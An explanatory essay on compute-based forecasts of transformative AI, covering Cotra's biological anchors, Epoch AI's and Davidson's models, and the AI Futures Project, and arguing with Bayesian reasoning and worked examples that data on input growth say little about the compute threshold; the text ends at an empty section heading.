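# Why new AI models tell forecasters more about input trends than about the compute needed for transformative AI

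## How a compute-based forecast arrives at a date

Compute-based forecasting is a method for estimating when AI will reach a distant milestone. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system that reaches it, looks at how fast the computation available to AI developers is growing, and works out the year in which they will have enough. The usual milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, gave the method its best-known form in 2020, and several later models use the same structure.

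The definition of TAI is loose, so some forecasters define it by statistics. The research institute Epoch AI's 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* dates TAI to the first year in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its earlier peak by 30 percent, or in which fewer than one billion people remain alive. Others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. The choice of milestone can change the forecast date considerably, but the arithmetic stays the same.

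### The parts of the calculation

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Forecasters express numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train is two OOM above GPT-3.

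Forecasters count compute rather than ideas or data partly because it is easy to count. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to Cotra's work, also points out that researchers had proposed many of the algorithms behind deep learning decades earlier, and that these became competitive only once people had enough compute to run them at scale.

Training compute alone understates progress, because researchers also make algorithmic progress, finding ways to get the same performance from fewer FLOP. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. The result is the FLOP a developer would have needed to get the same model with the base year's algorithms. A developer who trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and algorithms 100 times as efficient as the base year's has used 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

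The compute threshold, which much of the literature calls the training requirement, is the effective compute at which a model would first reach the milestone. It also needs a base year. Cotra stated her threshold in 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI's later work uses 2022 or 2023 algorithms, so the figures can't be compared directly. If algorithms improved by one OOM between 2020 and 2023, a threshold of 10^33 FLOP in 2020 algorithms is equivalent to 10^32 FLOP in 2023 algorithms. Moving the base year from 2020 to 2023 also lowers present effective compute by one OOM, so the distance between present effective compute and the threshold, which the date depends on, does not change.

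Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from 2023, has the cleanest statement of the next step. TAI becomes achievable in the first year in which A × I × F exceeds the threshold, where A is the algorithmic gain since the base year, I is the money that a developer spends on the training run, and F is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If A, I and F each grow by a constant factor every year, the logarithm of effective compute rises in a straight line, and the slope of that line is the sum of the three growth rates. The waiting time follows:

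T = (R − E) / g

Here R is the threshold and E is present effective compute, both as powers of ten, g is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year, and T is the number of years until effective compute reaches the threshold. Suppose developers get 4 times as much compute each year, through bigger budgets and cheaper hardware, and make their algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, so g is 1. This roughly matches recent growth, which Astral Codex Ten puts at 10.7-fold a year based on Epoch AI's data.

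Suppose two forecasters both accept g = 1. The short-timeline forecaster thinks the threshold is 3 OOM away and expects the milestone in 3 years. The long-timeline forecaster thinks it is 10 OOM away and expects the milestone in 10 years. Both make the same predictions about the size of next year's biggest training run, the cost of a chip, and how much further researchers will reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of performance. Their predicted input curves coincide until the milestone arrives. They disagree about where on the curve the threshold lies, and because nobody has reached that point yet, neither has to concede anything for three years.

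Published models rarely hold the growth rate g constant. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP and expected the fall in compute prices to level off after about six OOM. Epoch AI's tool similarly slows the growth of spending and algorithmic gains as they approach upper limits. It also runs many simulations, drawing each quantity at random from a range, and counts the share in which effective compute has passed the threshold by a given year. With its default settings, the median date for TAI was 2029 and the 90th percentile was 2084, though Epoch AI warned readers not to take these figures as its authors' overall view. The formula still holds if g is taken as the average growth rate from E to R.

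### From Moravec to the AI Futures Project

Compute-based forecasting is older than deep learning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of earlier work with the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who based their dates on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, predicted the late 2020s. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system, not only how fast a machine must run. Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE of 2025 kept a similar compute threshold and added the effect of AI on AI research itself. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now derives the threshold from benchmark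 results instead of the brain.

All of these models mix measurement with judgement, in different places. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra built her threshold from six comparisons with biology, ranging from the compute of one human childhood to that of all animal evolution, and chose the weight of each by judgement. She told the podcast AXRP (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021) that her model's threshold estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. For spending, hardware prices and algorithms she had trends to extend, which Epoch AI calls the relatively straightforward half of the exercise, but this also required judgement. The best measurement she had showed the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition task halving every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she suspected that researchers make faster progress on narrow benchmarks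 than they would on a transformative system.

Epoch AI's 2023 tool starts from a scaling law, a curve fitted to experimental results that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and training data. Turning the curve into a compute threshold requires estimates of how much text an AI must be able to write before a human judge can tell it from an expert's, and how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical one. Epoch AI polled its own staff on both and described the second as perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It estimated growth in spending and chip performance mostly from historical records. For algorithmic progress, it used a rate measured in computer vision and a multiplier, also from a staff poll, to adjust that rate for systems that might be transformative.

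Davidson, also working for Open Philanthropy, focused on g. In his model, hardware and algorithms improve faster when companies spend more on research, and faster still when AI does part of that research. This feedback depends mainly on the effective FLOP gap, the increase in effective compute between AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks (by economic value) and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four OOM, which he argued for at length but could not measure directly. With the default settings, the model reaches full automation around 2040. When Epoch AI switched off the effect of partial automation, the date moved back to 2053. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe GATE as treating the threshold and the automation of research the same way, and with its median settings it gives AGI in 2034.

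The AI Futures Model starts from data on time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. The modellers extend the rising line of METR's measurements and correct it for likely changes in the growth of compute and for AI's own contribution to research. They then guess which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder (AC), their term for AI that can replace all the human coders of a leading AI company. The line's slope therefore comes from data, but its endpoint is a judgement. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their parameter values rest on data and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

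An outside assessment comes down in much the same place. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND, credit compute-based models with resting on things one can measure, such as transistors, FLOP and dollars. They object that the step from "as much compute as a brain" to AGI is an assumption that nobody has demonstrated, and that neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has had a systematic independent replication. (Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND text, with human researchers directing and checking it, so it is better as a summary of known criticisms than as fresh analysis.)

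### Which number matters, and what could change it

Errors in the growth rate g also matter, and they shift the date more the further away the threshold is. An error of one OOM in R moves the date by 1/g years regardless of that distance. If g turns out to be 0.5 instead of 1, the short-timeline forecast moves from 3 years to 6, and the long-timeline forecast from 10 years to 20.

One can find roughly where the balance tips. Write σ_R for the uncertainty in the threshold and σ_g for the uncertainty in the growth rate. For small errors, σ_R contributes about σ_R / g years of uncertainty to the date, and σ_g contributes about (R − E) × σ_g / g² years. The growth rate is therefore the bigger problem whenever

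R − E > g × σ_R / σ_g

The threshold estimate in Epoch AI's 2023 essay has a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. If compute grows by 1 OOM a year (g = 1), with an illustrative uncertainty of 0.25 OOM a year, the tipping point is 12 OOM. Cotra's 2020 forecast had about that far to go, and Astral Codex Ten attributes its late date, around 2050, mainly to a growth rate that she set too low. At that distance, better data on inputs would have improved the forecast more than another comparison with the brain. For a forecaster who thinks only 3 OOM remain, a better threshold estimate would help more.

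The likelihood ratio is the standard way to judge whether a piece of evidence helps with R. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If both forecasters gave an 80 percent chance to a tenfold rise in effective compute next year, the ratio is 1 and the rise favours neither of them. If the long-timeline forecaster had given it only 20 percent, the ratio would be 4, and an onlooker who began at even odds should favour the short-timeline forecaster by four to one after seeing the rise.

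The absence of TAI so far is also an observation of this kind, and Epoch AI built it into the 2023 tool. The staff treated arrival as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs approach the threshold, then updated on eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without TAI. Under their settings, those years lower the odds of a 10^25 FLOP threshold relative to a 10^33 one by a factor of about 4.6, but lower the odds of a 10^28 threshold by a factor of only about 1.2. Non-arrival is therefore decent evidence about compute levels that developers have already reached, but rather poor evidence about the higher levels that forecasters argue over.

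This suggests that new AI models in general are much better evidence about E and g than about R. A release shows how much compute a developer could afford and how efficiently it used that compute, but forecasters with near thresholds and those with distant ones expected more or less the same release. The claim can hold only if the forecasters already agree on g and the news concerns inputs. Where they disagree on g, input data can settle part of the disagreement. A benchmark score might be evidence about R for anyone who accepts a step like the one from time horizons to the Automated Coder.

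Input growth must also not depend on the compute threshold, but in Davidson's model it does. His model puts a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOM) between AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AGI. If AGI is only 3 OOM away, the less capable AI must already exist and should already be speeding up research. If AGI is 10 OOM away, that AI is still 6 OOM away. People who hold these two views would therefore forecast different input growth, and measurements of how much AI now helps researchers could distinguish between their views years before AGI arrives.

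## Why data on input growth say little about the threshold

A forecaster can follow every training run and chip price for a year without changing their beliefs about the threshold R. This is a theorem of Bayesian statistics if their beliefs about R and the growth rate g are independent, meaning that learning the value of one would not change their view of the other. The forecaster can still learn about R if that assumption fails, if the milestone's absence rules out some thresholds, or if someone measures capability as well as inputs.

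### The independence argument

Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior, their probability distribution over an unknown quantity before they see the data. They multiply it by the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible value of the quantity, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the posterior, their distribution after seeing the data.

A compute-based forecast has two main unknowns, R and g. Suppose the data are a year's records of training runs, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. The probability of those records depends on how fast inputs grow. It doesn't depend on how much effective compute a transformative model would need, at least in a simple forecast where inputs grow in the same way until someone trains that model. So the likelihood is p(data | g), the probability of the data given g, with no R in it. If the forecaster's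 beliefs about R and g are independent, the prior is p(R) × p(g), and Bayes' theorem gives

p(R, g | data) ∝ p(data | g) × p(g) × p(R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The data appear only in a term that contains g. Adding up over all values of g therefore leaves p(R | data) = p(R), and the posterior for the threshold is identical to the prior.

Statisticians call a parameter non-identified when different values of it give the data the same probability. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state that once one fixes the parameter that the data do bear on, the posterior for the non-identified parameter equals its prior. An analyst can still compute a posterior for such a model if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", as Poirier (1998) puts it in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified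 Models*, because for some quantities the analyst only gets the prior back. The simulation behind a compute-based forecast will produce a smooth distribution of arrival dates, but a reader can't tell from the curve how much of its width comes from data and how much from somebody's prior over R.

In ordinary problems, enough data will overwhelm any prior. Someone estimating how often a coin lands heads ends up with a weighted average of their prior guess and the observed frequency. If their prior is worth 10 tosses, the observed frequency gets half the weight after 10 real tosses and 99 percent after 1,000. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian methods, sets out the theorem behind this and its conditions. One condition is that, as the data accumulate, parameter values far from the truth must fit clearly worse than the true value. Input records don't meet this condition, because thresholds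 3 and 10 OOM away fit them equally well. Even a monthly census of every data centre in the world would therefore leave the two forecasters as far apart on R as they started.

Researchers who study treatment effects face the same difficulty. They can observe how a person fares with a treatment or without it, but never both. As *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) explains, the data therefore contain no information about how strongly the two outcomes are associated, and estimates that depend on this association remain sensitive to the prior on it, even with a larger sample.

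Forecast dates can change a lot while R stays the same. Suppose both forecasters think g is about 1 OOM a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that growth in any single year varies around the long-run rate by about the same amount. Inputs then rise by 1.2 OOM in the first year, and both forecasters raise their estimate of g to 1.1. The short-timeline forecaster started with 3 OOM to go and has 1.8 left, so the expected time from the start to the milestone falls from 3 years to 2.6. The long-timeline forecaster started with 10 OOM to go and has 8.8 left, so the expected time falls from 10 years to 9. Neither has learned anything about the threshold, though someone who watched only the dates might take the larger change in the long-timeline forecast as evidence against it.

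Cotra's 2020 model treats the compute threshold as independent of input trends. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she gave the threshold a full distribution, with appreciable probability on anything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, but used single numbers for her forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Replacing one of those numbers with a better one changes the forecast date but not the threshold distribution.

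### The same problem in growth curves

Biologists face a version of this problem when they predict how large something will grow. Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, a 2023 paper in PLoS Computational Biology, examines tumour spheroids, which are small balls of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. While a spheroid is far below its maximum radius, the usual formula for its growth reduces to an exponential that doesn't include the maximum radius.

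The paper checks this with simulated data. It generates 22 measurements from the first five days of a spheroid that would eventually reach a radius of about 320 micrometres. These measurements determine the growth rate about as well as a noisier 21-day series did, but they set only a lower limit on the maximum radius, which must be larger than the sizes already observed.

Less noisy data wouldn't necessarily help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), a preprint on forecasting with S-shaped curves, describes a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the lower one reaches its halfway point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then could not distinguish them. The preprint also recounts the history of "peak oil" forecasts.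 In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak ever since while production rose, although they had plenty of data and good reason to think that oil is finite.

The standard logistic curve is a partial exception. Its ceiling slows growth slightly from the beginning, so three perfect measurements would in principle be enough to find it. But this early slowing helps little when the data are noisy. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data cover only the early and middle stages of growth. Sandberg and colleagues add that a forecaster who estimates a ceiling from early data by assuming a logistic shape gains only "spurious certainty", because the estimate comes from the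 assumed shape.

The early part of a growth curve may look the same wherever a ceiling or a compute threshold lies, though inputs can keep growing after developers pass a threshold. Similarly, *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that recorded cases grow at the same rate early in an outbreak whatever share of infections doctors report, so nobody can estimate that share until the outbreak has matured and growth has begun to slow.

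Whether a compute threshold affects input growth before developers reach it depends on the model. In the simple forecast it has no early effect, and the same is true of the ceilings in Sandberg's family of curves. In Davidson's model, input growth speeds up as developers get close to the threshold, much as logistic growth slows down as it nears its ceiling.

### Evidence from the milestone's absence

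The spheroid measurements did set a lower limit on the maximum radius, and the absence of transformative AI likewise sets one on R. How much a forecaster learns from another year without transformative AI depends on how much probability they had assigned to the range of compute that developers covered that year.

Suppose the short-timeline view is a normal distribution for the threshold, centred 3 OOM above present effective compute with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, and the long-timeline view is centred 10 OOM above it with a standard deviation of 3 OOM. Both exclude thresholds below present compute, because the milestone has not arrived. If inputs rise by 1 OOM in a year, the chance that the threshold lies within that stretch is 7 percent on the short view and about 0.1 percent on the long view. If the year passes without the milestone, the likelihood ratio of short to long is 0.930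 / 0.999, or about 0.93, so someone who started at even odds would now give the short view a probability of 48 percent.

More years add up slowly at first and then quickly, as the table shows for inputs that keep rising by 1 OOM a year.

| Years without the milestone | Likelihood ratio, short against long | Probability of the short view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 43% |
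| 3 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 9% |

The evidence is strong by the fifth year, two years after the short-timeline forecaster's central date has passed without transformative AI. The forecaster learns a little before then. After the first year, the average threshold under their distribution rises from about 3.1 to 3.3 OOM above the starting point, so their expected date moves about ten weeks later.

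A reader of the AI Futures blog, where Kokotajlo's group publishes its forecasts, asked whether the group's latest model was untestable until either an Automated Coder (AC) appeared or 2031 ended. That would be nearly right if the absence of an AC were the only evidence. The reader wanted the forecasters to name smaller milestones. Those would help only if people who hold the short and long views gave them different probabilities. A milestone that both sides expect next year would be no more useful than a chip price for deciding between the two views.

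The absence of transformative AI was still evidence against the lowest compute thresholds in Cotra's range. Her comparison with a human childhood put substantial probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used in training runs, and she slightly adjusted her distribution to allow for this.

Timing is also a problem, because TAI is defined by its effect on the world, and effects can lag behind capability. Sarma and colleagues separate the first appearance of a capability inside a company from its wide use and from measurable economic change. They cite research on the electrification of American factories, which found that productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after initial adoption. They doubt that AI would take as long, since software spreads almost instantly. But if the lag were only two years and inputs grew by 1 OOM a year, an unchanged economy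 today would be evidence only about thresholds up to the compute level of two years ago, leaving the latest 2 OOM untested. The absence of a milestone such as the AC is clearer evidence about its threshold, because the company that built an AC could observe it directly.

### When a forecaster links the threshold to the growth rate

The independence argument fails if the forecaster believes that R and g are related. Florens and Simoni show that when two parameters depend on each other in the prior, data on the identified one also change the distribution of the other. Input records are then still direct evidence only about g, but they also change the forecaster's beliefs about R through the relationship assumed in the prior.

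The size of the effect depends on how strongly R and g are correlated. Suppose the forecaster's joint prior is a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ. Learning g exactly then shrinks the standard deviation of R from σ_R to σ_R × √(1 − ρ²). If σ_R is 3 OOM, a correlation of 0.3 in either direction reduces it to 2.9 OOM, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 2.6 OOM. Halving it requires a correlation of about 0.87. The mean of R can move more noticeably. With ρ = −0.5, a growth rate one standard deviation above expectations lowers the expected threshold by 1.5 OOM.

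The feedback from AI to research in Davidson's model is one reason for a negative correlation, and spending might be another. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a genuine signal because investors have money at stake and make informed bets. If the heads of AI companies have private evidence that the threshold is close, they will presumably spend more, so a forecaster who sees spending jump should lower their estimate of R a little. But companies also spend to keep up with one another, or to sell products that fall far short of TAI, and a long-timeline forecaster who expects this would not be surprised by the jump. Spending seems to reflect imitation as much as inside knowledge, so the correlation is probably weak.

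The AI Futures modellers mention a different link, which is easy to confuse with either of these. In their forecast, long timelines go with slow growth, because they expect the supply of compute and human researchers to grow more slowly the further out they project. This links the threshold to the average growth rate over the whole period before it is reached, but not to growth this year, since both forecasters expect the same growth over the next twelve months. The link pushes distant dates further out, but it isn't a reason to revise R when this year's figures come in.

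No data set can settle what ρ should be. Any given milestone has only one threshold, and nobody has observed it, so there is no sample of thresholds and growth rates from which to calculate a correlation. The value of ρ has to come from a model of how AI progress works. Two people can therefore study the same records, and one can revise R while the other doesn't, without either making an arithmetic mistake. This may be part of the reason why, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions about timelines from the same data.

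### Working out the threshold from capability

Input records leave out what the models can do. If a forecaster also has a measure of capability, C, and finds that it rises steadily with effective compute, they can write

C = a + b × E

where a and b come from data on existing models. Let C* be the capability that the milestone requires. A model reaches C* when its effective compute equals R, so

R = (C* − a) / b

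This is the strongest available link, because every new model adds a point to the line and so provides evidence about R. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons for the same reason. The weakness is that C* is uncertain, so even if the forecaster knows a and b exactly, the standard deviation of R is still the standard deviation of C* divided by b.

In the model's documentation, Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, puts the time horizon that an AC needs at 125 years. A reader on the AI Futures blog, a self-described physicist, thought that one month at 80 percent reliability might already be enough for superhuman coding. Suppose, for illustration, that today's horizon is 8 hours and doubles three times for each OOM of effective compute. At 2,000 working hours a year, one month is a little over 4 doublings away, or about 1.5 OOM, and 125 years is about 15 doublings away, or 5 OOM. Better measurements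 of today's models can't close this gap of 3.5 OOM, because the two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the horizon required.

In a milder case, a forecaster's standard deviation for C* is 5 doublings, a factor of 32 in task length. Their standard deviation for R is then 5 / 3, or about 1.7 OOM. That is well below the 3 OOM in Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, but no amount of benchmark data would reduce it further.

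One reason is that forecasters haven't agreed on what the milestone is. Sarma and colleagues collect definitions of AGI that range from doing most human jobs as well as a typical person to matching the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They note that rewording a survey question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Some researchers avoid this problem by fixing C* in advance. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested AI systems on ten areas of human cognition and scored GPT-4 at 27 percent of AGI and GPT-5 at 57 percent, so on their scale C* is 100 percent by definition. A forecaster who wants a date for TAI must still decide whether a system that scored 100 percent would transform the economy, which is about as hard as deciding where C* lies.

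The line may not stay straight beyond the data. The AI Futures modellers expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. They argue that if an AI system will one day outperform humans at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which cannot happen under exponential growth. The physicist objected that a horizon only has to exceed what one person could do in a career, perhaps 10 years of actual software work, so it can pass that point and stay finite.

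The dispute has a large effect on R. If, in the same example, each doubling takes 10 percent less effective compute than the one before, the one-month requirement is 1.2 OOM away and the 125-year requirement is 2.6 OOM away. The gap between them shrinks from 3.5 OOM to 1.4, and any requirement, however long, is within 3.3 OOM. A forecaster who accepts the upward bend can be vague about C*, but only because the assumed curve already limits how far away C* can be, much as a logistic shape supplies a ceiling in the growth problem.

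Capability is also hard to measure. One commenter pointed out that METR tested most models with fairly basic scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and manage its own notes, and that better scaffolding might let the same model handle much longer tasks. One of the modellers replied that METR had since tried other scaffolds and was somewhat more confident in its results. He agreed that it would be reasonable to lower the AC requirement a little, but had not thought the effect large enough to make it a priority. Capability also varies between models trained with similar compute, and Sarma and colleagues warn that input levels do not uniquely determine it, so even a perfectly chosen C* would correspond to a range of compute levels.

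### How much each uncertainty adds to the date

If the errors in the threshold and the rate are independent and fairly small, the squares of their two contributions to the date add:

(sd of T)² ≈ (σ_R / g)² + ((R − E) × σ_g / g²)²

Suppose the threshold is 5 OOM away, with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, and inputs grow by 1 OOM a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Uncertainty about the threshold then contributes 3 years to the standard deviation of the arrival date, and uncertainty about the growth rate contributes 1 year. The errors add as squares, so the total is √(9 + 1), or 3.2 years. Learning the growth rate exactly would cut this only to 3.0 years, while learning the distance to the threshold exactly would cut it to 1.0.

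The balance is different when the threshold is far away and the rate is poorly known. Throughout the table, g is 1 OOM a year and the standard deviation of R is 3 OOM.

| Distance to threshold | sd of g | Years from threshold | Years from rate | Total | Total if g were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOM | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 12 OOM | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 OOM | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

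The tipping point from the previous section comes when the distance to the threshold and the rate of input growth have equal percentage errors. The time left until the threshold is the distance divided by the rate, so whichever has the larger percentage error adds more uncertainty to the forecast date. In the first row, the distance is uncertain by 60 percent and the rate by 20 percent. In the last row, the distance is uncertain by 25 percent and the rate by 50 percent, so the forecaster should spend their time on better records of inputs.

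Hardware prices in Cotra's model show why it matters how far ahead a forecast reaches. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* favored a rate closer to the recent pace, which one group had measured at a halving every 3.5 years. The two assumptions differ by less than 0.2 OOM over five years, which hardly anyone would notice in a forecast, but by 1.7 OOM over 50 years. The critique argued that slower hardware progress, together with proper uncertainty about all the input trends, would make Cotra's forecast both wider and later. One reply pointed out that extra uncertainty also thickens the early tail, and so should raise the probability of AGI by 2030.

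Both can be right, but the late tail grows more, because dividing by the growth rate g turns a symmetrical error in g into a lopsided error in the date. If the milestone is 12 orders of magnitude away, a growth rate of 1 order of magnitude per year means it arrives in 12 years. At 1.5 it arrives 4 years sooner, and at 0.5 it arrives 12 years later. With errors this large, the formula for the standard deviation is only a rough guide.

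The same lopsidedness came up around New Year 2026, when a reader asked the AI Futures team how much the next year of data should narrow the team's uncertainty about when an AC would arrive. One member answered that the uncertainty should fall in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that "it could easily go up". If the new data made timelines look shorter or about the same, the team would probably become at least slightly more confident. If timelines looked longer, the team might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years in the late tail.

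The expected fall is a general property of Bayesian updating. On average, new data never raise a forecaster's variance, although particular data can. Suppose the year's figures lower the estimate of g from 1 to 0.7 and halve its standard deviation to 0.1. The forecaster now knows the rate more precisely, but the 3 OOM of uncertainty in the threshold takes 4.3 years to cross instead of 3. With the distance still at about 5 OOM, the formula gives a total uncertainty of 4.4 years, up from 3.2.

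The reader had also asked how much the uncertainty would typically fall, but the answer didn't include a figure. In the 5 OOM example, input data confirming a growth rate of 1 could reduce the total by at most 0.2 years. A larger reduction would have to come from capability measurements or from evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. Kokotajlo told another commenter that he was eager to get good data on that speed-up so he could compare it with the model's predictions and adjust the parameters if they differed.

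## Threshold estimates from brains, evolution and scaling laws

Forecasters were estimating the compute threshold R before there were benchmark trends to extend. Cotra compared AI training with biology. Davidson adopted most of her result and estimated how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the earlier ones. Epoch AI extrapolated the prediction error of language models. These estimates supply the prior over R, which a year of data on inputs doesn't change. It therefore matters how people arrived at them and which observations could show them to be wrong before the milestone is reached.

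### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra assumed that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, then estimated how much compute went into "training" it. Because that question has no single answer, she made six estimates, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the compute a human brain performs from birth to peak productivity, which takes about a billion seconds (32 years). At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra put her median three OOM higher, at 10^27, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. She moved it up partly because GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. An informal comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had also found that human-made devices tend to cost 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

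The evolution anchor is the total compute of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed 10^4 FLOP per second. That is 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds of evolution.

The three neural-network anchors use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (number of data points)

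F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The number of data points depends on P, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). Cotra estimated P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, based on the ratios in existing networks. She estimated the data requirement at about 1,700 × P^0.8, based on experiments. With these central values, the model needs about 6 × 10^14 data points.

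Cotra called H, the horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer service calls may need feedback only every few seconds or minutes. But she expected a transformative model to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and natural selection, which produced that ability in humans, worked through feedback that came about once a generation. She therefore split the range from one second to 32 years into three parts, each spanning three orders of magnitude. For the part with the longest horizons, typically one year (3 × 10^7 seconds), the formula gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Her own median for this part, which allows for uncertainty in every term, is 10^38 FLOP.

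The genome anchor keeps the long horizons but cuts the parameter count P to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes, not all possible brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

| Anchor | What Cotra multiplied | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | brain's FLOP per second × 32 years × 1,000 | 10^28 (after the correction below) | 5% |
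| Short horizon | F × about 30 seconds × data points | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | F × about 5 years × data points for a genome-sized P | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | F × about 9 hours × data points | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | F × about 1 year × data points | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

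The medians cover 13 OOM, and each anchor has a wide spread of its own. An error of one OOM in F moves a neural-network anchor by almost two OOM, because a bigger model also needs more data. Cotra multiplied the lifetime and evolution anchors by a further factor with a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. Together, these spreads make the mixture range from roughly 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Matthew Barnett wrote in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and that the report did not move him much from that view.

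The weights are judgements, and Cotra acknowledged that they could be very different. She gave 80 percent to the long-horizon anchor or less compute being enough, but could see how someone might say one third. That person would put two thirds of the probability on the evolution anchor or beyond, and their median threshold would be several orders of magnitude higher than hers without any new fact about AI.

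### Removing compute levels already reached

Cotra adjusted her estimates for the compute levels that developers had already reached, using AlphaStar as her reference point. It took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train in 2019. She reasoned that companies would have spent far more if a transformative model had been within reach. So she set the probability of a threshold below 10^23 FLOP to zero, applied gradually smaller reductions between 10^23 and 10^27, and left probabilities above 10^27 unchanged. The lifetime anchor lost about 30 percent of its probability, the short-horizon anchor about 10 percent, and the others less than 5 percent each.

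If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year since GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it is now near 10^29 FLOP, measured in terms of 2020 algorithms. That is past the lifetime anchor's median and 2 OOM short of the short-horizon anchor's. Ruling out compute requirements below that level would remove more than half of the lifetime anchor, which had only 5 percent of the weight, and a slice of the short-horizon anchor. The other anchors, which hold 75 percent of the weight, would hardly change. Six years of very fast growth have therefore tested only Cotra's lowest-compute hypothesis.

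### Experiments that could separate the anchors

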